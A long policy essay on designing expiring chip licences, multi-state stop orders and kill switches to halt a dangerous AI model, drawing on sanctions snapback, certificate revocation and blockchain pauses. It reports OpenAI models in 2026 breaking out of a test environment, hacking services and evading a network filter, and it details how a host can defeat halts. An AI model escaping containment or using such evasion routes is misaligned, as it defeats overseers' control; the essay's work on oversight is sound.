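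Iran, Russia and China denied that this had happened. They argued that the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves and had not completed its procedure for resolving disputes, so their notification was void. The Europeans replied that they had begun that procedure in January 2020, and pointed to Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was far above the agreed limit. On 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to end, Iran, Russia and China declared that it and all its restrictions had expired.

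The United States had set off a similar dispute in August 2020, two years after it left the agreement. It claimed that it could still give notification because the resolution listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and when the United States announced that the sanctions were back, almost no other country applied them.

Both disputes were about the notification. Sanctions relief did not lapse on a fixed date, as a weekly licence would, so somebody had to start the thirty days by giving notice, and opponents could challenge that notice. A licence with a fixed expiry date leaves less to argue about. Sanctions also depend on governments to enforce them, and Russia and China would not enforce these. Chips that stopped by themselves would avoid that problem, except in a country that could alter its chips or make its own.

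### What exists and what someone would have to build

Some of the parts are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 runs only firmware with a valid signature and blocks a return to older versions, according to Nvidia documentation reported by Petrie (2024). Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors under the name Intel On Demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this product as a commercial precedent.

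Nvidia has also developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, now covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, and Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it.

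The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to establish where advanced chips are, but it would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Congressional leaders have cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, but it still has to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Bill Foster, one of its House sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, Infobae reports. The stricter bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. A US law of this kind could create the hardware for expiring permission, but it would not by itself give other states a share of the key.

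Much of that hardware exists only as proposals. Ansari classes off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. He gives his lowest rating, "speculative", to schemes in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. His open questions include what to do when a signatory does not respond. For a licence designed to lapse without enough signatures, the halting threshold determines the outcome, but the designers would still have to choose that threshold. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build into a chip.

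Estimates of the time required depend on how much of the chip has to change:

- Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could take three months to prototype, six to make robust and about a year to reach customers. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in the same year that engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.
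- Ansari repeats an estimate of 18 months to four years for development by leading chip firms, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread.

Ansari's figures add up to between five and a half and eight years. A project begun in April 2026, when he published them, would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. The firmware route looks much quicker, and its main obstacle seems to be that nobody has required it. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as a matter for research and development.

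### Cost and interruption

Petrie estimates that a security block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 tight, because each block also needs protection against attackers who measure its power consumption or disturb its voltage. But even if a block needed ten times as many transistors, a thousand blocks would use the same 0.5%, and an attacker would still face a thousand separate circuits.

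Interruptions are likely to be the larger problem. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic, because it also disrupts other work on the same system. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND that would instead slow the chips to 1% of their normal performance when a licence expired. A training run that takes a week would then take almost two years. But 100,000 chips at 1% can do roughly the work of 1,000 at full speed, which is more than enough to run a finished model. Slowing the chips could therefore halt training while the model continued to answer questions.

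Petrie and Aarne's group suggest another way to soften the effect, a "baseline ruleset" that would always permit small clusters and certain approved work, so that chips could run popular models without a licence. However, no one could force users to accept a later correction to the baseline, and the group concede that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its approval. States that might want to halt a model should therefore keep it off the list of approved work.

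### Who would control the switch

Few governments will want to depend on chips that foreigners can turn off. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because it would give control to the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States. TRT World reports that even Nvidia's location software led China's cybersecurity regulator to question the company about backdoors. Nvidia denies that there are any.

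Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" and would reduce it by requiring approval from several major states. Shared signing prevents one government from granting licences alone, but one government can still withhold them if the halting threshold *h* is one. A state that fears foreign control may care more about the power to withhold. Nine suspicious states might therefore accept a halting threshold of four more readily than Buterin's threshold of one, unless they also adopted his rule that a refusal stops everybody.

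Shared signing also leaves the manufacturer with a good deal of power. In the firmware design, whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can release firmware that ignores licences or stops the chips. A flexHEG would accept updates only if the required parties approved them, and Petrie's embedded blocks have their rules built into the hardware. A manufacturer could still hide a flaw in either design before the chips left the factory. The proposed safeguards are open designs and inspectors who take sample chips apart, but countries without a chip industry would have to find inspectors they trusted.

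### Chips already sold

Rules that apply only to new chips leave the old ones in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips without any such mechanism will make up a significant fraction of the world's computing power during a substantial transition period. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock grows with every year of delay, so they favour mechanisms that engineers can add to existing machines.

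Firmware updates could reach some of them. Petrie suggests making the update compulsory, or a condition of the warranty and of permission to buy more chips. An updated chip could prove with a signed report that it would no longer accept the old firmware. These incentives should work on large companies that buy new chips every year, but smugglers have no warranty to lose.

Older, unlicensed chips would also make up a shrinking share of computing power as new chips were added. One estimate that Petrie cites has the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip required a licence, unlicensed chips would provide less than 4% of total computing power after four years. They would still have as much computing power as all Nvidia chips had when the rule began. Their owners might fall behind in training new models, but they could easily run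 a stolen one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines offline licensing with a worldwide register of chips, export controls and limits on production. Barnett adds that chips are much harder to bring under control once many small owners have them. He proposes that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors can count the chips.

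## Adding a stop order that a minority can sign

Under a six-of-nine licence, a model stops only when four states refuse to renew the licence. If the parties want two worried states to be able to stop the model, they could raise the renewal threshold to eight, but then any two absences would also stop it. The alternative is a stop order, a signed command for a device to stop operating. The model keeps running unless somebody signs one, so an absent state no longer counts as an objector.

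### Two signatures instead of four refusals

The nine states would share two signing keys. Any six could sign licences with one of them, and any two could sign stop orders with the other. The chips would follow a few extra rules:

1. On receiving a stop order, a chip checks the signature and confirms that the order names its data centre.
2. It discards its unused allowance and its current nonces, so that no earlier licence will work.
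3. It rejects new licences until it receives a signed restart order.
4. It ignores any restart order with a lower serial number than the latest stop order, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

The chip also needs permanent memory, such as a fuse, to record each stop order. Otherwise, it would go back to accepting licences after someone turned the power off and on again. Petrie's security blocks can safely lose all their data when the power goes off, because they restart without an allowance.

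The comparison below shows the advantage, using the two invented figures from earlier. Each state misses one signing in twenty and has a 0.4 chance of recognising a dangerous model. The comparison also assumes that a stop order always reaches the chips.

| Arrangement | Failed weekly renewals in a year | Chance of halting a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-of-nine licence | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Eight-of-nine licence | 3.7 | 0.93 |
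| Six-of-nine licence and two-of-nine stop order | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A stop order also works faster than refusing to sign a licence. With weekly licences signed two days ahead, a refusal takes between two and nine days to stop a model, whereas a stop order takes effect when it arrives.

A key that any two of nine states can use would be dangerous for licences, because separate pairs could approve rival models. The same low threshold does no harm for stop orders, because two pairs that both order a halt do not contradict each other. The key would still work with seven shares missing, so the states are unlikely to lose it. A thief would need only two shares, but could use them only to stop the model.

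### Who can restart the model

Suppose A and B sign a stop order and the other seven states think the model is safe. If any six states can sign a restart order, the seven can undo the halt within minutes. A and B can sign another stop order, and the seven can undo that one too.

For the halt to last, the states that did not sign the stop order must be too few to restart the model. If *h* states sign it, *n* − *h* remain, and this number has to be smaller than the restart threshold *r*. The lowest restart threshold that protects the objectors is therefore

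r = n − h + 1,

which is eight when two of nine states can order a halt. This is the formula that converts a halting threshold into an approval threshold, and it applies here because restarting a model is a positive action. For irregular rules, the parties can use the dual. A coalition may have the power to restart only if the states outside it cannot sign a stop order.

If six states must sign a restart, a lasting halt takes four states. Two of them sign the stop order, and all four refuse to sign the restart. Four states can already stop the model by refusing to renew its licence, so the stop order only lets two of them start the halt earlier.

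An eight-of-nine restart key has the same weaknesses as any other eight-of-nine key. After a halt, two states can demand concessions before they sign the restart, and if the parties have lost two shares, the halt is permanent. But the states need this key only after a stop order, while they need a licence every week. If there is one stop order a year and each state again misses one signing in twenty, they could expect 0.07 failed first attempts to restart a year, compared with 3.7 failed renewals. They could also retry a failed restart the next day.

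The restart threshold has to cover every way of restarting the model, including installing new firmware that ignores stop orders. The chips could require eight signatures for new firmware while a stop order is in force. A decryption key's threshold, however, is fixed once the states have their shares. If six states can unlock the weights at a data centre not named in the order, they can run the model there. Preventing this would require a decryption threshold of eight from the start.

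### Halts that lapse

The parties may not want to let two states halt a model indefinitely. The order could therefore lapse after a fixed time, during which the two states could present their evidence. If they convinced two others, the four could keep the model stopped by refusing to renew the licence.

Suppose it takes five days to convince the other two states. If the order only paused the chips and left their licences valid, the halt would have to last 14 days, because a refusal can take another nine days to take effect. If the chips discard their licences on receiving the order, as in the rules above, five days are enough, because the chips need new licences when the halt ends and the four states can refuse to sign them.

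Without a limit on repetition, A and B could sign a new order whenever the old one lapsed and so halt the model indefinitely. The chips could enforce a waiting period. With 14-day halts and a 28-day wait after each, two objectors could stop the model for a third of the time. Alternatively, each state could be limited to signing one order a year. Nine states could then issue at most four orders a year, and A and B could issue only one without help. Limiting each pair of states to one order a year would be much weaker, because nine states form 36 pairs.

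A halt that lapses also requires a clock that the chip's owner cannot change. An owner might try to slow the clock to extend a time-limited licence, or speed it up to end a stop order early, so the chip needs protection against both.

### When the host blocks the order

All of this assumes that the order reaches the chips. Petrie and colleagues' objection, that a chip's owner can block an order to stop, holds however well the parties design the order, under four assumptions:

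- The device decides whether to run using only its clock, its memory and the messages it has received.
- The host can discard any message on its way to the device, but cannot forge a signature.
- The device keeps running when the objecting states are merely silent, as long as enough other states sign its licence.
- The other states send the device the same messages whether or not the objectors have signed a stop order.

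The argument compares two possible versions of the same week:

1. A and B are silent because their offices are closed. The other seven states sign a licence, the host delivers it, and the device runs.
2. A and B sign a stop order. The host discards it and delivers the licence from the other seven states.
3. The device receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must behave the same way. Since it runs when A and B are silent, it also runs when they have ordered it to stop.

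A device that stopped when the host blocked the order would also have to stop when A and B were only absent. It would need a message from at least one of them to run, and such a message is an approval. If the device had to stop whenever any two states were silent, it would need approvals from eight of the nine to run. Against a host who controls communications, a stop order therefore adds nothing to what the states can achieve by withholding approval. With a six-of-nine licence, four states are still needed to halt the device, even if the agreement allows two to sign a stop order.

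Random choices would not help the device, because it would run with the same probability in both cases. An alarm that stops the device when it loses contact with A and B would not help either, because the device would then need regular messages from them to keep running.

Stop orders can still be useful, because many hosts would deliver them. A developer who has made an honest mistake may welcome a quick halt, and a careless one may not have prepared to block it. An order can also arrive before a host turns hostile. The states could station an inspector inside the data centre to deliver the order by hand, although a determined host could remove the inspector. A radio receiver in each chip would make the inspector unnecessary, but the host could shield the building from the signal.

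### A signed statement that no stop order exists

One fix is to have the device run only if it has a recent signed statement that no stop order exists. Discarding a stop order would then not help a host unless he could also obtain that statement.

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed something similar for ordinary signing keys. A key's owner would register it with a bureau that collected reports of stolen keys. The bureau would issue a "certificate of health" stating that it had received no evidence of the key's loss or theft since registration. Anyone who received a message signed with the key could ask for a recent certificate before trusting the message.

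But somebody has to sign the statement, and some coalitions can block that too. If a single bureau signs it, that bureau can halt the model on its own, by refusing or by breaking down, and can also issue a false statement on its own. If any six of the nine states can sign, the seven that want to run the model can issue a false statement. A and B can be sure of preventing this only if the statement needs eight signatures. Any two absent states would then block a true statement too, so the requirement would have the same effect as an eight-of-nine licence.

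In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum explain why it is hard to provide a statement that no stop order has been issued. Concluding that nobody has revoked something requires complete and current information about revocations, and a large network can at best give everyone recent information. A statement signed on Monday cannot rule out a stop order signed on Tuesday, so the interval between statements delays a halt just as the interval between licences does. Petrie and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that it is harder for an authority to prove it has not issued a licence than to prove it has, because a licence is itself proof that the authority issued it.

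The repair works better if some of the other states are honest. Suppose the agreement obliges every state to stop signing these statements once it has seen a stop order, and A and B publish their stop order. If two of the other seven states obey, only five signers remain, which is too few for a statement that needs six of the nine. Halting the model still takes four states, but A and B only have to persuade the other two to follow a rule they have already accepted, rather than convince them that the model is dangerous. If a state signs anyway, it has signed a false statement, which the objectors can show to everyone else.

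### Revoked certificates on the web

Web browsers have had the same problem with blocked messages for decades. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's website presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the bank. If a thief steals the matching private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. But the certificate's signature remains valid, so a browser that doesn't learn of the revocation will still accept the certificate until it expires.

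A browser can ask the authority whether it has revoked a certificate, but sometimes it gets no answer. ImperialViolet (2014), a blog on web security, describes how the browser can then hard-fail by rejecting the certificate or soft-fail by accepting it. All the major browsers soft-failed, because a missing answer usually has an innocent cause. For example, public wireless networks may block the authority's servers until the user has signed in.

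An attacker who can intercept the connection to the bank can usually block the check as well. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) therefore compares soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A successful check also took a median of about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. The developers of Google's Chrome browser planned to replace these checks with a list of important revocations, sent through Chrome's update system. An attacker would then have to block updates constantly from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking a check during the attack. The host of a data centre could do this fairly easily, since he controls every cable into the building.

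Rivest wanted to replace revocation with fresh evidence, the simplest kind being a recently issued certificate. He criticised revocation lists partly because they contain negative statements. Li and Feigenbaum disagreed, because a complete list also shows that every certificate not on it is still good. They were concerned about individual revocation notices, because if one fails to arrive, the recipient may go on accepting a revoked certificate. A stop order is also an individual notice, so it carries the same risk.

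The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, cuts their maximum life from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. No member voted against it. According to the ballot, revocation depends on several parties acting in time, which they often fail to do, while expiry dates and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable".

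Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, now offers certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gave the unreliability of revocation as a reason. A thief who blocks every revocation check can use a stolen key for up to 90 days with an ordinary Let's Encrypt certificate, but for less than a week with one of these. DigiCert explains that the industry's rules do not require authorities to support revocation for certificates that expire within seven days. But the short certificates are optional, because many website owners have not automated their renewals. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, reports that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

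The problem is worse for an AI chip in one respect, because the chip belongs to the host, who may want it to miss the order. Browser makers have a reason to detect false certificates, which would harm the browser's owner. Rivest argued that whoever accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence has to be, because they bear the risk of a mistake. With a dangerous model, other countries share the risk, so they would want the chip itself to enforce the time limit. Hard-failing would be more practical for chips than for browsers, though, because a data centre has staff who can restore a broken connection and does not depend on hotel Wi-Fi.

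### Emergency pauses in smart contracts

Stop orders work more reliably on blockchains. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold large sums of money. A thief who finds a flaw may be able to empty the contract long before its users can vote on a response, so some contracts let a small committee pause them.

Under ZK Nation's *Schedule 3 ZKsync Security Council*, three members of the Security Council can freeze ZKsync, a blockchain network, for 12 hours, and six can freeze it for seven days. During a freeze, only an emergency upgrade can change the network's software. Tally's *[ZIP-15] Update ZKsync Security Council Parameters*, a proposal from 2026, reduced the council from twelve members to eight. It left the threshold for the short freeze at three and kept the other thresholds at the same percentages of the membership.

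The change in the council's size affects who can lift a freeze. OpenZeppelin (2024), in a security review of the twelve-member version, reported that nine members could lift any freeze, so if three members froze the network, the other nine could unfreeze it at once. A restart threshold of ten would have prevented this. If the unfreezing threshold also kept its percentage, it is now six of eight, and the five members who did not sign a short freeze cannot lift it, so the three who signed are guaranteed their 12 hours. In the version that OpenZeppelin reviewed, the council had to wait three days between short freezes, so three members who kept freezing the network could halt it for at most a sixth of the time.

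These pauses work because many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the same ledger and process its entries in the same order. Once a freeze is in the ledger, every node rejects the transactions it forbids. A thief could run the contract on his own machine and ignore the freeze, but nobody else would accept the balances he computed. A host who ignores a stop order still benefits, because the model's answers are useful to him even if nobody else accepts them.

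A chip could use a ledger too, by running only if the host showed it recent entries without a stop order, so the host could not hide an order by presenting an old copy. The argument from blocked messages would then not apply, because its last assumption would be false. The computers that sign the ledger would pass on what A and B had said. A stop order with two signatures could therefore work against a hostile host, even though the chip would keep running if A and B were merely absent. But the computers that sign the ledger would have blocking coalitions too. If each entry needed signatures from two-thirds of them, about a third could halt every chip by going offline, and two-thirds could leave a stop order out. The states would have to trust whoever ran those computers not to side with the host.

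### Forethought's kill switches

Forethought's proposed AGI project would have kill switches in its data centres "which leadership from all founding members have access to". Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone or several would have to agree. It also does not specify who could turn a data centre back on, and its draft treaty does not mention the switches.

The wording most naturally suggests that each of the nine leaders could use a switch alone. The halting threshold would then be one, and a lasting halt would need a restart threshold of nine. If all nine leaders had to act together, the US could prevent a halt by refusing, and the switches could not stop a US defection as intended.

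A switch that one leader can use alone could also help the US take sole control. The US could switch off the foreign half of the project's computing power and cut the connections to its own data centres. If a second signature were required, the US would need an ally to do this, and the other founders could still order a halt without the US.

The argument from blocked messages applies to the switches inside the US, so the other founders would have to use them before the takeover was complete, perhaps when the US first expelled their staff or restricted their access. They might hesitate, because a mistaken halt would anger their most powerful partner.

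If a stop order arrived in time, cutting the power would erase the readable weights from memory. If the data centre had stored only encrypted copies, restarting the model would require the key that Forethought proposes for the weights, which takes six founders to use. Any four founders could then keep the model halted by refusing to approve a restart.

### False alarms and abuse

Requiring a second signature prevents most false halts caused by independent mistakes. Suppose each of nine states has a 1% chance in any week of wrongly concluding that a safe model is dangerous. If one signature were enough, there would be about 4.5 false halts a year. With two signatures there would be one about every six years, and with three, one about every 240 years. The 1% is invented, and each extra signature would help less if the states tended to make mistakes at the same time.

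Stop orders also make sabotage harder. A rival can block an eight-of-nine licence by disabling two offices, but to obtain a two-of-nine stop order, he has to steal two shares and forge it or persuade two governments to sign it.

Those governments should not be able to stay anonymous. When parties combine partial results into one ordinary signature, the signature usually looks the same whichever parties took part, so two states could halt a model and deny it. The chips could instead require a separate signature from each state that orders a halt, but they would then have to store nine public keys for stop orders. Rivest faced a similar choice with messages that declare a key stolen. He would act on an anonymous message but preferred to be able to identify the sender.

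Limits on time and use reduce the damage further. *Emergency Brakes* sets out the right of a committee at Lido, a service that holds customers' cryptocurrency, to pause withdrawals. Three of the committee's six members could pause them for 11 days, but only once, and the right expired on 1 March 2026. Lido chose the length so that its token holders could vote, and vote again if too few took part the first time. It says it doubled the time such a vote needs and added a day. If Lido's other rules delayed the voters' decision, five of the six members could make the pause indefinite, according to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*.

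Restricting the mechanism to one use limited abuse, but Lido had to replace it after every pause and every expiry. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes a permanent successor, which still limits the length of each pause. States might also prefer a reusable stop order, since after a false alarm a single-use order would leave them with no protection until they agreed on a new one.

A false alarm does the most harm when nobody can reverse the halt. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum post, proposes running a model entirely on encrypted data, so that it can neither receive nor produce readable text without a shared key. Custodians who saw signs of bad behaviour would destroy their shares. With a six-of-nine key, four custodians could stop the model this way, and the host could not prevent it by blocking messages. But the custodians could not restart the model if they were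 wrong. Petrie and colleagues are more cautious about irreversible measures. Their sealed chips would erase their secrets, and could disable themselves permanently, if someone tampered with the enclosure. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the rest of the chip so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

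## Rehearsing a halt from refusal to standstill

An agreement may give two states the power to halt a model, but the model may keep running when they use that power. The host may have saved some licences, it may discard a stop order, and some of its chips may lack a device that checks for permission. The parties can find many of these faults in advance by working through one objection on paper and then staging it on real machines.

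### One objection under three designs

Suppose nine states share control of a model that is running on 100,000 chips. If they use licences, they sign one every Monday, which takes effect on Wednesday and lasts seven days. On the Wednesday after a signing, two states conclude that the model is dangerous. The other seven disagree and want to keep it running. What the two can do depends on which of these designs the states chose:

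- Design A: any six states can unlock the weights, and the chips need no further permission.
- Design B: the chips need a weekly licence signed by eight states.
- Design C: the chips need a weekly licence signed by six states, but any two can sign a stop order, and a restart then takes eight.

Under design A, the two states cannot stop the model. Six states have already unlocked it and its weights are in the chips' memory, so it would keep running even if all nine now refused.

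Under design B, the two states refuse to sign on the following Monday. The other seven are one signature short, so the chips stop on Wednesday, a week after the two decided. If they had decided just after a signing, the halt would have taken nine days. Announcing the decision early would not speed up the halt. It would give the two time to persuade the others, but it would also give the host a week to copy the weights or move the work elsewhere. If they say nothing until Monday, the host has two days.

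Under design C, the objecting states sign a stop order at once, and the chips stop within minutes if the host delivers it. If the host discards it, the chips keep running, and on Monday the other seven states can supply the six signatures needed for the next licence. The objectors would have to persuade two of those seven to refuse in order to block it.

| | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
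| Who can halt the running model | Nobody, by withholding shares | Any two states | Any two, if the order arrives; otherwise any four |
| Longest delay | No limit | Nine days | Minutes for an order that arrives; nine days for four refusals |
| What keeps running | Everything | Chips without an enforcing device | The same chips, or everything if the host blocks the order and fewer than four states refuse |
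| Who can restart the model | The operator, if it kept the file key or readable weights; otherwise any six states | Any eight states | Any eight after a stop order; any six after refusals alone |
| What defeats the halt | The first unlock | Saved licences, uncovered chips, or one of two objectors giving in | The same, and a host that discards the order |

Only Design B lets two states stop the licensed chips against the host's will. But at the rate of absences assumed earlier, it would also stop them by accident nearly four times a year. Design C avoids most of these accidents and is faster when the host cooperates, so the choice between them depends mainly on how much the states trust the host.

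### The chips without an enforcing device

Suppose that a tenth of the chips have no working enforcing device, perhaps because they are old or because someone has disabled it. When the licence runs out under design B, 90,000 chips stop and 10,000 keep running.

This slows training considerably. If the chips are H100s, the remaining 10,000 would need 29 days to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, compared with just under three for the whole fleet. A year-long halt would still leave time for twelve such runs. To prevent any such run in that time, the states would have to reduce the number of uncovered chips to below about 800, or 0.8% of the total.

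Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A terabyte of weights fits into the memory of 13 H100s, and two ordinary servers hold 16, so the 10,000 chips could run about 625 copies at once. Even if the states covered 99.9% of the chips, the remaining hundred could run six copies. To stop a finished model, the states therefore also have to keep readable weights away from the chips they have not covered. They could do this by unlocking the model only inside enclaves that check for a licence, but one readable copy outside would be enough to defeat the halt.

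The uncovered chips could also be split among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Two such sites could hold all 10,000 uncovered chips, so the states could not safely exempt sites of that size from inspection.

The same work describes a way to restrict training without new chips. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but it could still run eight copies of a finished model.

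### A test on part of the fleet

These calculations depend on figures that the states would have to measure. They could do so by letting the licence lapse on some of the chips. A test of 5,000 chips that keeps them idle for three days would cost about 0.04% of the fleet's annual capacity. For design B, the test could run as follows:

1. Inspectors list every chip, its location and whether it has an enforcing device. They also list every known copy of the weights, and note which copies are readable and who has the file keys.
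2. The states count the unexpired licences, including any that the host has saved, and calculate when the last one should run out.
3. Shortly before a signing, the inspectors choose 5,000 licensed chips at random from all the sites. The operator moves hospitals and other essential users to different chips.
4. Two states withhold their signatures for the chosen chips. The other seven make a real attempt to license them, and the host tries to use their incomplete licence.
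5. The inspectors record when the two states decided, when they refused, when the licence expired and when the last chip stopped. They compare the chips' own reports with electricity meters and network traffic.
6. Seven states try to restart the chips and should fail. An eighth then joins them, and the restart should succeed.

The inspectors should measure how long the last chip takes to stop, not the average chip, since a few chips are enough to run the model. Electricity use provides a rough check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5,000 busy chips use up to about 3.5 megawatts, and most of that demand should disappear when they stop. But a meter for the whole site would not reveal sixteen chips that kept working.

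Design C needs an additional test. The states could send a stop order to all 5,000 chips and have the host deliver it to only half of them. The other half should keep running until four states refuse a licence. If they stop earlier, something other than the order has stopped them, and the service may be more fragile than the states believed. Design A has no licence to test, but the operator can switch off a server and check whether reloading the model requires six states' shares.

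The states can run partial tests only if they license chips separately. With a universal signature like Buterin's, they would have to set up a small test fleet with its own keys, and would learn less about the real fleet.

Each kind of failure suggests a different repair:

| Bad result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips run after their last licence has expired | A faulty enforcing device or a slow clock | Move the check into hardware that the host cannot alter |
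| The chips stop, but later than calculated | Saved licences, or signing too far ahead | Limit each chip's allowance and how far ahead the states can sign |
| Seven states produce a licence that the chips accept | Someone else can use an eighth share, or the threshold is wrong | Create a new key and deal new shares |
| A stop order arrives late or not at all | The host's network, or the host itself | Raise the number of states that must sign a licence |
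| All 5,000 chips stop, but their work continues elsewhere | Spare chips and another readable copy | Cover more chips and confine the weights to enclaves |
| Eight willing states cannot restart the chips | Lost shares or broken equipment | Replace the shares, or accept a lower restart threshold |
| Seven states can restart the chips | A second route, such as new firmware | Require eight signatures for that route too |

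If all 5,000 chips in the drill stop, the states can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of the 90,000 licensed chips would fail to stop. That could still leave about 54 chips running, enough for three copies of the model. The estimate also assumes that chips fail independently and that the host has not prepared them for the test, so the inspectors should choose them shortly before it. A drill also cannot establish whether two governments would actually refuse under pressure from their allies.

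### What inspection and registration have to supply

Random tests cover only the chips on the inspectors' list. To find the others, the states need a register that records where each chip goes after it leaves the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because such sites may be hard to detect and advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would establish where the chips are, for instance by counting them in data centres, and then use cameras to make sure they stayed there. If the factories' records showed 100,000 chips and inspectors could find only 97,000, the states would have to assume that the missing 3,000 were running.

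Counting and cameras could begin immediately, but only if the host lets inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location by its response times, as Nvidia's tracking software does. This would need less access, but an owner who extracted the chip's private key could make it appear to be somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify* stresses that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. So for a halt in the next few years, access for inspectors may matter more to the states than a better chip.

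The inspectors also have to check that the enforcing devices are present and working. How many chips they need to examine depends on how few bad ones would matter:

| Chips without a working device, out of 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 800 | About 370 |
| 13 | About 20,600 |

In a few days, inspectors could therefore rule out a gap large enough for a major training run, but they would have to examine a fifth of the fleet to rule out one large enough for a single copy of the model.

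During a halt, inspectors also have to know whether the chips that can still run are training a model. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But if inspectors watched 1,000 groups of chips, ten of which were secretly training, and the software were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would flag nine or ten of the groups that were training and about fifty that were not. The 95% figure also comes from data centres whose operators were not hiding anything, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

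Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can resist a determined state forever. This is a reasonable standard for deterring violations, but a halt also depends on how soon inspectors discover them. If inspectors visit once a month, a host could disable the devices on 10,000 chips the day after one visit and complete a run of 10²⁵ operations before the next.

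Al Ramiah and colleagues compare controls on computing power to taxation. An expiring licence works like withholding tax from wages, which prevents evasion, and inspection works like an audit, which finds evasion afterwards. They add that an auditor needs a written rule to check against. If an agreement's only wording were "halt the model", inspectors would not know whether a smaller training run, a safety test or an old service for customers was a violation.

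### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Such a list of covered activities mattered when OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures that followed. A second pause began in September, after a model in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

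| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Frontier models in research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs without those abilities | OpenAI restored some work "fairly quickly", but much of the work on its Astra model was still paused on 18 August |
| Announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products | Two weeks, though the largest planned run was still on hold |
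| From 20 September | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | Work with less capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI ordered these pauses itself, on its own machines, so it could stop the work without a shared key. Even so, the September incident revealed a fault that a rehearsal might have found. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

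Under a rule OpenAI published in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Despite this rule, there was confusion in September about whether to stop the run, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A rehearsal should therefore measure how long people take to decide as well as how long the machines take to stop.

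On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. Each job has an identifier. Before answering a request, the software that runs the model checks with the central service whether the job may continue. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. If the service fails, the software refuses every request.

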